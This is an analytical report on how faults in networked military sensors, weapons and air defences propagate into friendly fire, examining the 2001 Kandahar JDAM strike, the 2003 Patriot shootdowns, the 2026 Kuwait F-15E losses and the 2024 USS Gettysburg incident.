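# Cascading failures in networked autonomous military systems: how one faulty or compromised node can lead to friendly fire

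## How military platforms share data, and how one fault can spread

Modern armed forces link their ships, aircraft, ground units, drones and weapons by radio, so that one can act on what another detects. A wrong value in one place can therefore cause a wrong action elsewhere, sometimes an attack on friendly troops. A cascade is a series of failures in which each one causes the next or makes it more likely. The problem is older than autonomous weapons. A 2001 airstrike in Afghanistan is a very simple example, involving one man on the ground, one bomber and one bomb.

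### The airstrike near Kandahar

On the morning of 5 December 2001, a US Army Special Forces team was camped with Afghan fighters loyal to Hamid Karzai north of Kandahar, the last city in Taliban hands. Jets had already bombed the Taliban who remained on a nearby ridge. An Air Force controller, whose job was to direct aircraft onto targets, was talking to the crew of a B-52 bomber overhead. At about 9:30 the B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound bomb, which landed on the Americans and Afghans who had requested the strike.

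The bomb was a Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that uses GPS to steer it to a set of coordinates, normally to within 13 metres, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire*. It could not detect what was at those coordinates.

Three accounts trace the wrong coordinates to a battery change in the controller's GPS receiver. *Weapon of Choice*, ARSOF History's official account of US Army special operations in Afghanistan, explains that after a battery change the receiver displayed its own position until the operator re-entered the enemy's. If he forgot, he could give the bomber his own position as the target, and the bomb would fly there. The book says only that "initial indications revealed" this. In March 2002 the Los Angeles Times article *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gave the same explanation more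 firmly, citing defence officials who spoke anonymously while the military was still studying the event. It reported that the airman had changed the batteries, had not re-entered the target, and had radioed in the wrong numbers. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* instead describes the restarted device itself as transmitting the aim point to the aircraft, but its version is less detailed than the newspaper's.

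Two Americans died at once and a third later that day. The Afghan toll is much less certain. The Pentagon's first briefing, summarised in *Defense Department Report, December 5*, reported five Afghan deaths, and a spokeswoman soon raised the figure to six. Karzai's brother and a wounded bodyguard told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 had died, and the chief spokesman of US Central Command said he had no reason to challenge them. *The Wrong Target* (Rasmussen, 2007), a US Navy commander's staff-college thesis on air attacks that hit the wrong people, reports 23 Afghans killed and about 50 people injured. Nobody kept an official count of the Afghan dead, but a figure above twenty has better support than the Pentagon's early figures.

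The first briefing also placed the explosion about 100 metres from friendly forces, which suggested that the bomb had missed. Later accounts placed it on their position. The bomb worked, and in a sense so did the receiver, since the position it displayed was accurate and the only error was in how it was labelled.

### Tracks, identities and the shared picture

In this report, a node is any platform, sensor, weapon or program that sends data to others in a network or acts on data it receives from them. The receiver, the bomber and the bomb were all nodes. A node is faulty if it is wrong by accident and compromised if an adversary has altered its data or behaviour.

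Military nodes mostly exchange tracks. A track is a system's running record of one detected object's position, movement and identity (friendly, hostile or unknown). Several platforms combine their tracks into a shared picture, which they act on. This picture can be wrong even when all the equipment works. In Afghanistan and Iraq, troops who feared being bombed by their own side drew thousands of no-fire zones around themselves, and Rasmussen notes that these zones did not move when the troops did. Many stayed on aircrews' displays after the troops had left the area.

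Identity is harder to establish than position. The oldest electronic aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that friendly platforms answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that a platform is friendly, but a missing answer proves little, because enemies, airliners and friendly platforms with broken transponders all fail to reply correctly. Rasmussen wrote in 2007 that there was still no universal system for identifying either targets or friendly forces.

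Link 16 is the radio network on which US and allied forces exchange tracks, positions and orders. Members take turns transmitting in short time slots while the others listen. In some slots, a platform sends a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message, which reports its own position and identity. For other objects in the air or at sea, the member with the best data on an object is responsible for reporting it, and the others hold back their own reports. This saves radio time and keeps duplicates off the screens, but many members may then see only one member's version of an object.

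An aircraft carrier, its aircraft and its escorts depend heavily on one another. The carrier relies on cruisers and destroyers for most of its longer-range missile defence. Because of the Earth's curve, a ship's radar 15 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, that leaves less than a minute and a half to respond. A radar aircraft at 7,500 metres has the same missile above its horizon from more than 350 kilometres away, so its tracks are very valuable to the escorts. The fighters in turn depend on the escorts to recognise them. A returning jet approaches ships that are watching for incoming threats, and its safety depends on its IFF reply, its PPLI and the crews' knowledge of when and where to expect it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own carrier.

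When several sensors report the same object, computers combine the reports into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion. A common method weights each report by its claimed precision, using one divided by the square of the expected error. Suppose two radars, each with an expected error of 100 metres, report an aircraft's position correctly, while a third node reports a position 500 metres off with an expected error of only 10 metres. The third report gets about 98 per cent of the weight, so the fused position is roughly 490 metres wrong. Correcting this would take a great many more accurate radars. Practical systems first reject reports that are too far from the existing track, but this catches large errors far more easily than small ones.

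### Four routes from one node to others

Propagation is the passing of an error from one node to another through data, behaviour or load.

The Kandahar coordinate spread as false data. Such an error can also start with a person. On the fourth day of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American A-10 attack aircraft struck a company of US Marines. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*, investigators found that a Marine air controller south of the company had called in the strikes because he thought no unit was farther north than his own. His mistake reached the pilots by the same kind of path as an error from a receiver would have.

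A node can also mislead others without sending a message. If the lead vehicle in a convoy brakes or swerves for no good reason, the vehicles behind it correctly detect the movement with their own sensors and respond to it. Checking messages for errors doesn't catch this problem, because every measurement is accurate.

The third way a fault can spread is by increasing the load on other platforms. When one ship's radar fails, its neighbours must watch more sky and handle more tracks with the same crews and missiles, which makes them more likely to make mistakes. An incident in Afghanistan in March 2002 comes close to this. According to Rasmussen, an AC-130 gunship left the convoy it was escorting to answer calls from other ground units. When it returned, its crew mistook the convoy's lead element for an enemy force ahead of the convoy and opened fire, killing a soldier. The gunship was drawn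 away by extra demand rather than another aircraft's failure, but the effect on the convoy was much the same, because the crew lost track of which vehicles were friendly.

The last route is a shared flaw. During an attack on Iraqi air-defence sites in February 2001, more than 20 satellite-guided glide weapons missed their targets in the same direction and by the same distance, according to Rasmussen. An error that uniform points to a common source. The weapons had not passed the error to one another, so cutting the radio links between them would not have prevented any of the misses. This is a common-cause failure, in which several nodes fail together because they share a flaw or an input. It can look exactly like a fast cascade from outside, but the remedies differ because the error does not spread between nodes. Isolating a bad node stops a spreading error, but the only real protection against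 a shared flaw is to use nodes that differ from one another or to find the flaw before it causes a failure.

### When a failure grows

An error that travels may die out or multiply. Whether it grows depends on how many further nodes each affected node affects, on average. Call that number *R*, as epidemiologists do for infections. If *n* other nodes use a node's output and each has a chance *p* of going wrong as a result, then

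*R* = *n* × *p*.

If each affected node passes the failure to fewer than one other node on average (an *R* below 1), the failure tends to die out. The expected total number of affected nodes, including the first, is then 1/(1 − *R*), which is two when *R* is 0.5 and ten when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the expected number of newly affected nodes rises with each step until the network runs short of unaffected ones. When *R* is 2, for example, the fifth step alone is expected to add 32 nodes.

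Broadcasting makes *n* large, so *p* has to be very small to keep *R* below 1. With 20 listeners, a 4 per cent chance of error at each gives an *R* of 0.8, while 10 per cent gives 2. This calculation treats all nodes as alike, but they seldom are. A radar aircraft that supplies data to a whole fleet matters more than a frigate at the edge of it. An error can also reach many nodes at once without spreading further, as when 20 ships accept a false track and none of them passes it on.

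A failure can also cause a disaster without growing, so *R*, which describes how far a failure spreads, is a poor guide to how many people it kills. Near Kandahar, each node passed the error to exactly one other, and the chain ended in a single explosion.

### From a corrupted node to friendly fire

Friendly fire is an attack on one's own or allied forces by forces that meant to hit an enemy. The US military definition that Rasmussen quotes also requires an intent to kill the enemy. An adversary who seizes a drone and flies it into its owners is therefore carrying out an enemy attack. A compromised drone causes friendly fire when the adversary corrupts its reports and a friendly crew fires on friendly forces because of them. This kind of friendly fire requires four steps.

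1. A node sends a wrong value. The cause may be a fault, a slip, tampering, or spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Automation can help here: a receiver that passed a measured target straight to the aircraft, with no numbers to re-enter, would remove the slip made near Kandahar. The price is that nobody reads the value before it leaves.

2. Another node accepts it. Weapons that fly to coordinates ended the need for aircrews to find the target with their own sensors before release, as Rasmussen points out, and so removed a check that crews used to make as a matter of course. Software could put one back. Military officials told The Christian Science Monitor that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile from so large a bomb, and a program that compared the target with the controller's own position would have raised an alarm. But software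 applies only the checks that somebody has written, and a false value that passes them once will probably pass in every copy.

3. The value becomes a hostile identification. In 2001 this took no extra work, since a position sent as a target arrives already labelled as the enemy. In air defence a crew or a computer infers hostility from speed, height, course and a missing IFF reply. A computer can weigh more of this evidence than a tired operator can. It can also turn one bad input into a definite symbol on a screen, with the doubt stripped out.

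4. Somebody, or some program, acts before anyone corrects the error. A correction has to begin with a person or machine noticing, then reach the shooter while the shooter can still stop. Automation shortens the time available, and after release a bomb such as the JDAM leaves none.

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. If one wrong value in ten gets through each of the last three steps, one in a thousand ends in an attack. With one of those barriers removed, one in a hundred does. This calculation underestimates the risk when the barriers share a weakness. An aircraft that loses electrical power, for example, may lose its IFF reply and its PPLI together, so the two safeguards are not independent.

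### The early warning and the evidence so far

Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, gave an early warning about AI in these chains. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), he argued that large numbers of sensors and weapons with AI components would interact in ways nobody could model. He compared this to the stock-market crash of 2010 and to Mirai, malware that in 2016 took over home routers and video cameras and used them to knock out major Internet services for hours. He wrote that markets and communications networks generally recover from cascading failures, but that a cascade in AI that selects targets, controls fire or responds automatically to incoming aircraft and missiles might not allow recovery.

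He argues that people may take longer to realise that an enemy controls a system when they are absent, far away, or only approving targets that an algorithm has picked. He adds that because weapons share code, an attacker who can seize one drone may be able to seize all of them. This is a common-cause failure if the attacker breaks into each drone separately. If the malicious code instead spreads from drone to drone over their own radio links, it is propagation, and the flaw they share makes each step easier.

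Eckersley mainly feared that the automated forces of rival states would react to one another and start or widen a war by accident. Friendly fire was not his main concern, and his evidence for instability came from civilian systems. The paper therefore gives a reason to expect trouble but does not document a case of it.

No published investigation has traced a friendly-fire event to an autonomous node compromised by an adversary. Secrecy may partly explain this, as may the difficulty of telling tampering from malfunction after the wreckage has burned. Any assessment of the risk therefore has to rely on other evidence. Friendly-fire incidents involve real weapons, crews and decision times, but most began with faults and confusion rather than an attack. Experiments on sensor networks, drone swarms, convoys and AI agents do include an attacker, but most end before any weapon is involved. Power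 grids and telephone networks have had full-scale cascading failures, but they have no equivalent to declaring an object hostile and shooting at it.

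## Air defences that fired on allied aircraft: Iraq 2003 and Kuwait 2026

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in one morning. None of the published findings mentions enemy tampering, so the nodes were at worst faulty, not compromised. The inquiries into the 2003 incidents explain in unusual detail how a wrong identification can pass through an automated air defence system and lead to a missile launch.

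### How a Patriot battery identifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several truck-mounted launchers and a control cabin where two soldiers sit at radar screens. The computer compares each track's speed, height and IFF reply with stored profiles and shows the result as a symbol on the screens. A battalion command post directs several batteries.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's research on Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns, describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among many more objects, and Hawley considered the automatic logic too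 brittle to handle ambiguous cases reliably there.

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defence units were there to stop ballistic missiles, according to the US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the panel estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. At three million sightings, an error rate of one in a million would still produce about three wrong identifications.

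The Army had reason to expect Patriot to misclassify some tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had revealed these errors, but that the findings never reached operator training or procedures. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado that had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, reconstructs what the Patriot crew saw.

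The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for them. The stored profile for these missiles was very broad because it covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

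Two kinds of IFF might have saved the aircraft. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground staff had checked the transponder before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. A power failure might also have prevented a Mode 1 reply, but the board still judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

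The crew also had little information about the surrounding airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, though still with a human crew. With more information about the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The board thought that the poor connection might also explain the missing Mode 1 codes, so the late equipment may have weakened both the crew's awareness of nearby aircraft and its ability to identify friendly ones by code.

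The published summary does not give the engagement mode, but it attributes the launch to the crew. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the crew fired at a range of 25 kilometres while monitoring up to 50 tracks, a day after successfully engaging an Iraqi ballistic missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had acted in perceived self-defence and within their rules.

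The RAF board believed that the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But waiting looked dangerous because the jet had been classified as a missile. A jet flying at 250 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, while a missile flying three times as fast takes 33. A wrong classification can therefore make a crew think it has less time to check the target.

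Early accounts partly blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed reports that the Tornado had not used the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that those procedures did not account for the Patriots' positions. The board's reviewing officer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

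IFF could also fail because too many radars used it at once. An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained described exercises in which queries overloaded aircraft transponders. Failure can spread this way because each radar that queries an aircraft can make it harder for other radars to get an answer. Adding more radars as a safeguard could therefore make IFF less reliable, although no inquiry blamed overload for the Tornado shootdown.

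### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no casualties, according to a Central Command statement carried by Fox News. Government Executive reported that the battery's crew had left it in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the system had misidentified the jet as an enemy. The published accounts do not give the IFF result or how long the pilot had to decide.

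The battery's radar began tracking the F-16, and the pilot took this as evidence that an enemy was about to shoot. The error spread because the pilot misread the radar's behaviour. No false track passed between the battery and the jet, so there was no corrupted data for a check to catch.

The pilot probably did not know whose radar it was. The Defense Science Board says the aircraft's crew believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, raised the same possibility in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, says the Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known. It also quotes another F-16 pilot who was glad that the Patriots had one fewer radar to target him with.

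That pilot's remark shows how earlier encounters could have affected later ones. Patriots had regularly been locking on to friendly jets, and many aircrews considered them a greater threat than Iraq's missiles. Crews that were targeted usually manoeuvred, released chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), or asked a radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. Such a request could correct the error, but the pilot had to go through someone else while under threat.

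The incident gives some support to the fear that friendly systems will fire back at one another, because a battery on automatic, with nobody at its screens, drew fire from its own side. But only the F-16 fired. Hawley's 2007 paper counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the whole war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against the allied jets they destroyed, so none was against the F-16. Several other locks also ended without a pilot shooting, so the chance that any one lock would lead to an attack was low.

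It might not stay low if aircraft automatically attacked any radar that locked on to them. The F-16's weapon was also a real anti-radiation missile, which Patriot crews were allowed to shoot at in self-defence. A crew that saw one coming would have had good reason to treat the aircraft that fired it as hostile. Both sides could then have kept fighting while following their rules, but on 24 March the damage to the radar ended the fight.

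### The F/A-18 and the corroborated missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they kept the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what happened. A Patriot battery identified one jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command post ordered two missiles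 launched, and the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Hawley gives a different version of the order. In it, the officer in charge at the command post said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, reached much the same conclusion from unnamed sources. The two accounts fit together well, and Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries. Hawley's version and the earlier one may describe the same order, since in automatic mode "ready" in effect meant "fire".

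Riggs's sources said the crew could have pressed a key to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The Patriots launched before anyone pressed it. The safeguard added after the Tornado shootdown required a human decision, but the person who made it thought he was deciding something else. Neither Hawley nor the newspaper's account of the summary gives an IFF result.

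The accounts also differ on whether the track was a real aircraft. Central Command's summary described a real jet that operators misidentified, but did not explain the error. Hawley says that the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it receives a pulse from another radar instead, the timing doesn't correspond to any object's distance, but the computer may still calculate a position from it. Several such positions in a row can look like an object moving very fast.

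Hawley believes that the interceptor flew towards this nonexistent missile, switched on its own seeker for the final approach, and found White's jet instead.

Radars working close together are a plausible source of the interference, but the evidence is incomplete. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, and soldiers told him they had never seen this before operating in Kuwait. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told him every radar was reporting a separate track and the combined input confused the computer. Hawley does not identify the radars responsible. According to Riggs's sources, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made an exact reconstruction nearly impossible.

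The second report deserved less trust than it got, whatever produced the track. Suppose that each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. If the same interference affects both, or one repeats the other's track, both may be wrong nearly once in 100. Riggs's sources said that the symbol on the screen indicated tracking by several batteries, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the firing battery. These details made the track more convincing but did not necessarily add independent evidence.

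The screens were also misleading after the shot. A few seconds later, they showed the missile as destroyed, and the crews celebrated. Nothing on the display warned other batteries that an aircraft had been hit.

Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly repeated the mistake. On its screen, the symbol for the other F/A-18 changed from unknown object to ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the battery near Karbala, so they examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White had lost contact with the command post when fifteen ballistic missiles appeared on its screen at once. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, the error went no further where officers had time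 to check it or a recent reason to doubt it.

They might have had that reason sooner if units had shared what they saw. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. Weeks later, no warning about false tracks had crossed the region, although the network could spread such a track in seconds. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, confirms that units in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not share information about anomalies.

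Investigators disagreed about the crews' responsibility. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures but gave no details in its public summary. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command post. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

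The Defense Science Board recommended better communication between air-defence systems and more operator control. Better links would probably have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had too little outside information, but would have helped less near Karbala, where each report made the others more convincing. A link reduces the risk only if it brings in evidence from a source with different weaknesses, such as an aircraft's own position report.

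The Army did improve the links. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for the battalion command posts and software that was better at classifying and correlating tracks. During the war itself, after White's death, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They didn't fire again, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such permission to be practical, so the restriction largely removed the defence along with the danger to allied aircraft.

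### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The 2026 shootdown happened in Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March (the evening of 1 March in Washington), the third day of the American war with Iran. U.S. Central Command confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. The statement did not say what kind of weapon had hit the jets, and said the cause was under investigation.

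Within days, press reports suggested that a fighter, rather than missiles fired from the ground, had shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Central Command declined to comment. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which three people familiar with initial reports said that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

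The physical evidence is consistent with this. Video appeared to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested the jets were hit from behind by heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. TWZ made a similar argument but could not confirm the newspaper's report and did not rule out a ground-launched missile.

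In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who hid their faces and wore no insignia (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They said they had flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait below 50 feet and in radio silence, then bombed Camp Buehring, a US Army base. According to them, the raid confused the Kuwaitis so badly that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es.

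Central Command's mention of Iranian aircraft makes some kind of raid credible, but it doesn't connect a particular raid to the shootdown. The pilots placed their mission on the second day of the war, 1 March, while the F-15Es were shot down on the morning of the third day. The difference may come from time zones or loose wording. Even if the raid happened as described, pilots flying back to Iran could not have known what a Kuwaiti pilot had been thinking. Binnie still described the single-fighter report as uncorroborated.

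None of these accounts establishes a network failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. There is no public evidence that a false track reached the Kuwaiti fighter over a data link, that a ground controller assigned it the wrong targets, or that a display labelled the Americans as hostile. The pilot may equally have misidentified them by eye. Kuwait said only that it had taken "joint technical measures" afterwards, a phrase too vague to identify the cause. The former fighter pilot found the mistake hard to explain, because allied pilots learn to query an unknown aircraft electronically and then identify it visually, and because a missing IFF reply is not enough to justify an attack. But Kuwaiti forces had good reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

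### Why one mistake cost one aircraft in Iraq and three in Kuwait

In Iraq, each shootdown destroyed one aircraft of a pair. The Patriots tracked each aircraft separately, so a wrong label on one did not automatically apply to the other. The second F/A-18 was in danger only once its own symbol changed, and by then a different crew was looking at it.

A fighter pilot may identify a formation as a whole, so if one Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down all three F-15Es, a single misidentification of the group could explain all three losses. The pilot could also have misidentified each jet separately for a shared reason, such as missing IFF replies from all of them. Either explanation is far more likely than three independent misidentifications. The public evidence doesn't settle which of these happened.

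The F-15E losses do not establish a cascade either. In a cascade, the first loss would have caused the next or made it more likely, for instance if one F-15E's evasive turn had made the others look hostile. One pilot repeatedly acting on the same mistake is not a cascade, although the number of losses is the same. The mistake could be corrected in the short time between shots. But as TWZ points out, a heat-seeking missile need not trigger any warning before it hits, so the F-15E crews may not have known that an ally was attacking them until it was too late to call him off.

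## A cruiser that fired on its own carrier's jets: the Red Sea, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, fourteen months before the losses over Kuwait, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier that Gettysburg was protecting. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser's crew thought both aircraft were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the region for about a year.

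The Navy released its investigation, 152 heavily redacted pages, in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) sums up the causes in one sentence: the cruiser and the rest of the strike group had trained together too little, sailors on the cruiser had not challenged the mistake forcefully enough, and the group lacked cohesion. That sentence doesn't mention equipment, but journalists who read the released report found that the systems meant to mark the jets as friendly had been failing for weeks.

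### The faults before the shootdown

Gettysburg commanded air defence for the strike group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew had little practice doing this job with this carrier. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December. A strike-group official quoted by Air Force Times wished the ships had trained together at sea for more than two days, because they had no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

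Sailors told the investigators that the cruiser's IFF often failed, in several ways that came and went. Each could hide a friendly aircraft's identity:

- **Stale replies.** The screen kept showing old IFF replies instead of new ones. A jet flying at 200 metres a second covers 12 kilometres in a minute, so a reply one minute old marks empty sky, while the jet appears elsewhere with no reply beside it.
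- **Missing Mode 5 replies.** Mode 5 is the encrypted military form of IFF that succeeded Mode 4. When the screen did not show these replies, an aircraft that had answered correctly looked just like one that had not answered.
- **Replies that did not correlate with the shared tracks.** Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a network through which ships and radar aircraft pool their radar measurements and compute common tracks, accurate enough to aim missiles with. An IFF reply arrives separately, and software must decide which track it belongs to. If this step fails, the system has both a track and a friendly reply but does not connect them, and the track stays unidentified.

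The report also lists "IFF spiral tracks", which the press accounts do not explain.

The jets' PPLI messages should have made up for these failures, because the jets send them without being queried. But Link 16, which carries the messages, was also unreliable. Investigators found that its performance aboard Gettysburg had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, with repeated losses in the final days and hours. They also listed a PPLI problem among the ship's deficiencies.

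Before the investigation came out, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the shootdown, relayed a report that the jet had not been transmitting on Link 16. Later evidence points more towards the cruiser. In Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, said the ship's own IFF and PPLI systems were deficient. Staff elsewhere in the strike group also saw friendly tracks for at least one of the targets, so some identifying data was getting through.

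Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, part of the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system, which affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination. Yet the strike group left the IFF failures largely unaddressed, Air Force Times reports, and the sailors on duty that night did not know that IFF was failing.

### The evening of 21 December

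The Truman's aircraft were about to make their first strike on the Houthis, and Gettysburg had not helped plan it. The air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing for the night, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and some units never received it.

The times that follow are from Air Force Times and are apparently all in Zulu time (UTC), three hours behind Yemen. The strike aircraft launched at around 5 p.m. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.

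The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns. It also meant crews could no longer use the original plan to tell which friendly aircraft were still flying.

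As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that during their return the watch changed in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew tracks and fires on targets. The new operators had not heard about the IFF malfunction.

Gettysburg also had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired the missiles, because its helicopter was landing. Ships commonly do this because powerful radio emissions can endanger people on deck and disturb a helicopter's electronics. An E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar aircraft, was overhead and might have filled the gap, but it was having trouble with its radar.

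Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired, so the three-hour outage alone cannot explain why the jets lacked friendly labels. The PPLI fault and the IFF failures explain that better. The outage may have made it harder for the cruiser to keep count of aircraft earlier, while they were launching and changing tasks.

### How two jets became two missiles

Gettysburg's crew tagged both jets "unknown" rather than "friendly", which accurately described what the operators knew. The dangerous step was then taking the jets for anti-ship missiles. No published account explains exactly how the crew came to do so, but the circumstances all made this mistake more likely. Enemy missiles had come in that evening, and Business Insider reports confusion over whether the attack had ended. The jets were heading towards the ships, as aircraft do when coming in to land. The radar may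 also have picked them up late, when its full coverage returned.

The crew's belief that every friendly aircraft had landed probably did the most harm. It implied that any aircraft still approaching was hostile, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm this. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence of a threat when the system is faulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 friendly jets and two missiles approach a ship in one night. If the identification systems fail to label one friendly jet in 100, the crew can expect 0.2 unlabelled jets, so an unlabelled object is a missile about nine times in ten. If they fail to label one in four, the crew can expect five unlabelled jets, and an unlabelled object is a missile less than three times in ten. The screen looks the same in both cases. Because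 nobody had told the new watch about the fault, it could not tell how weak the evidence from an "unknown" label was.

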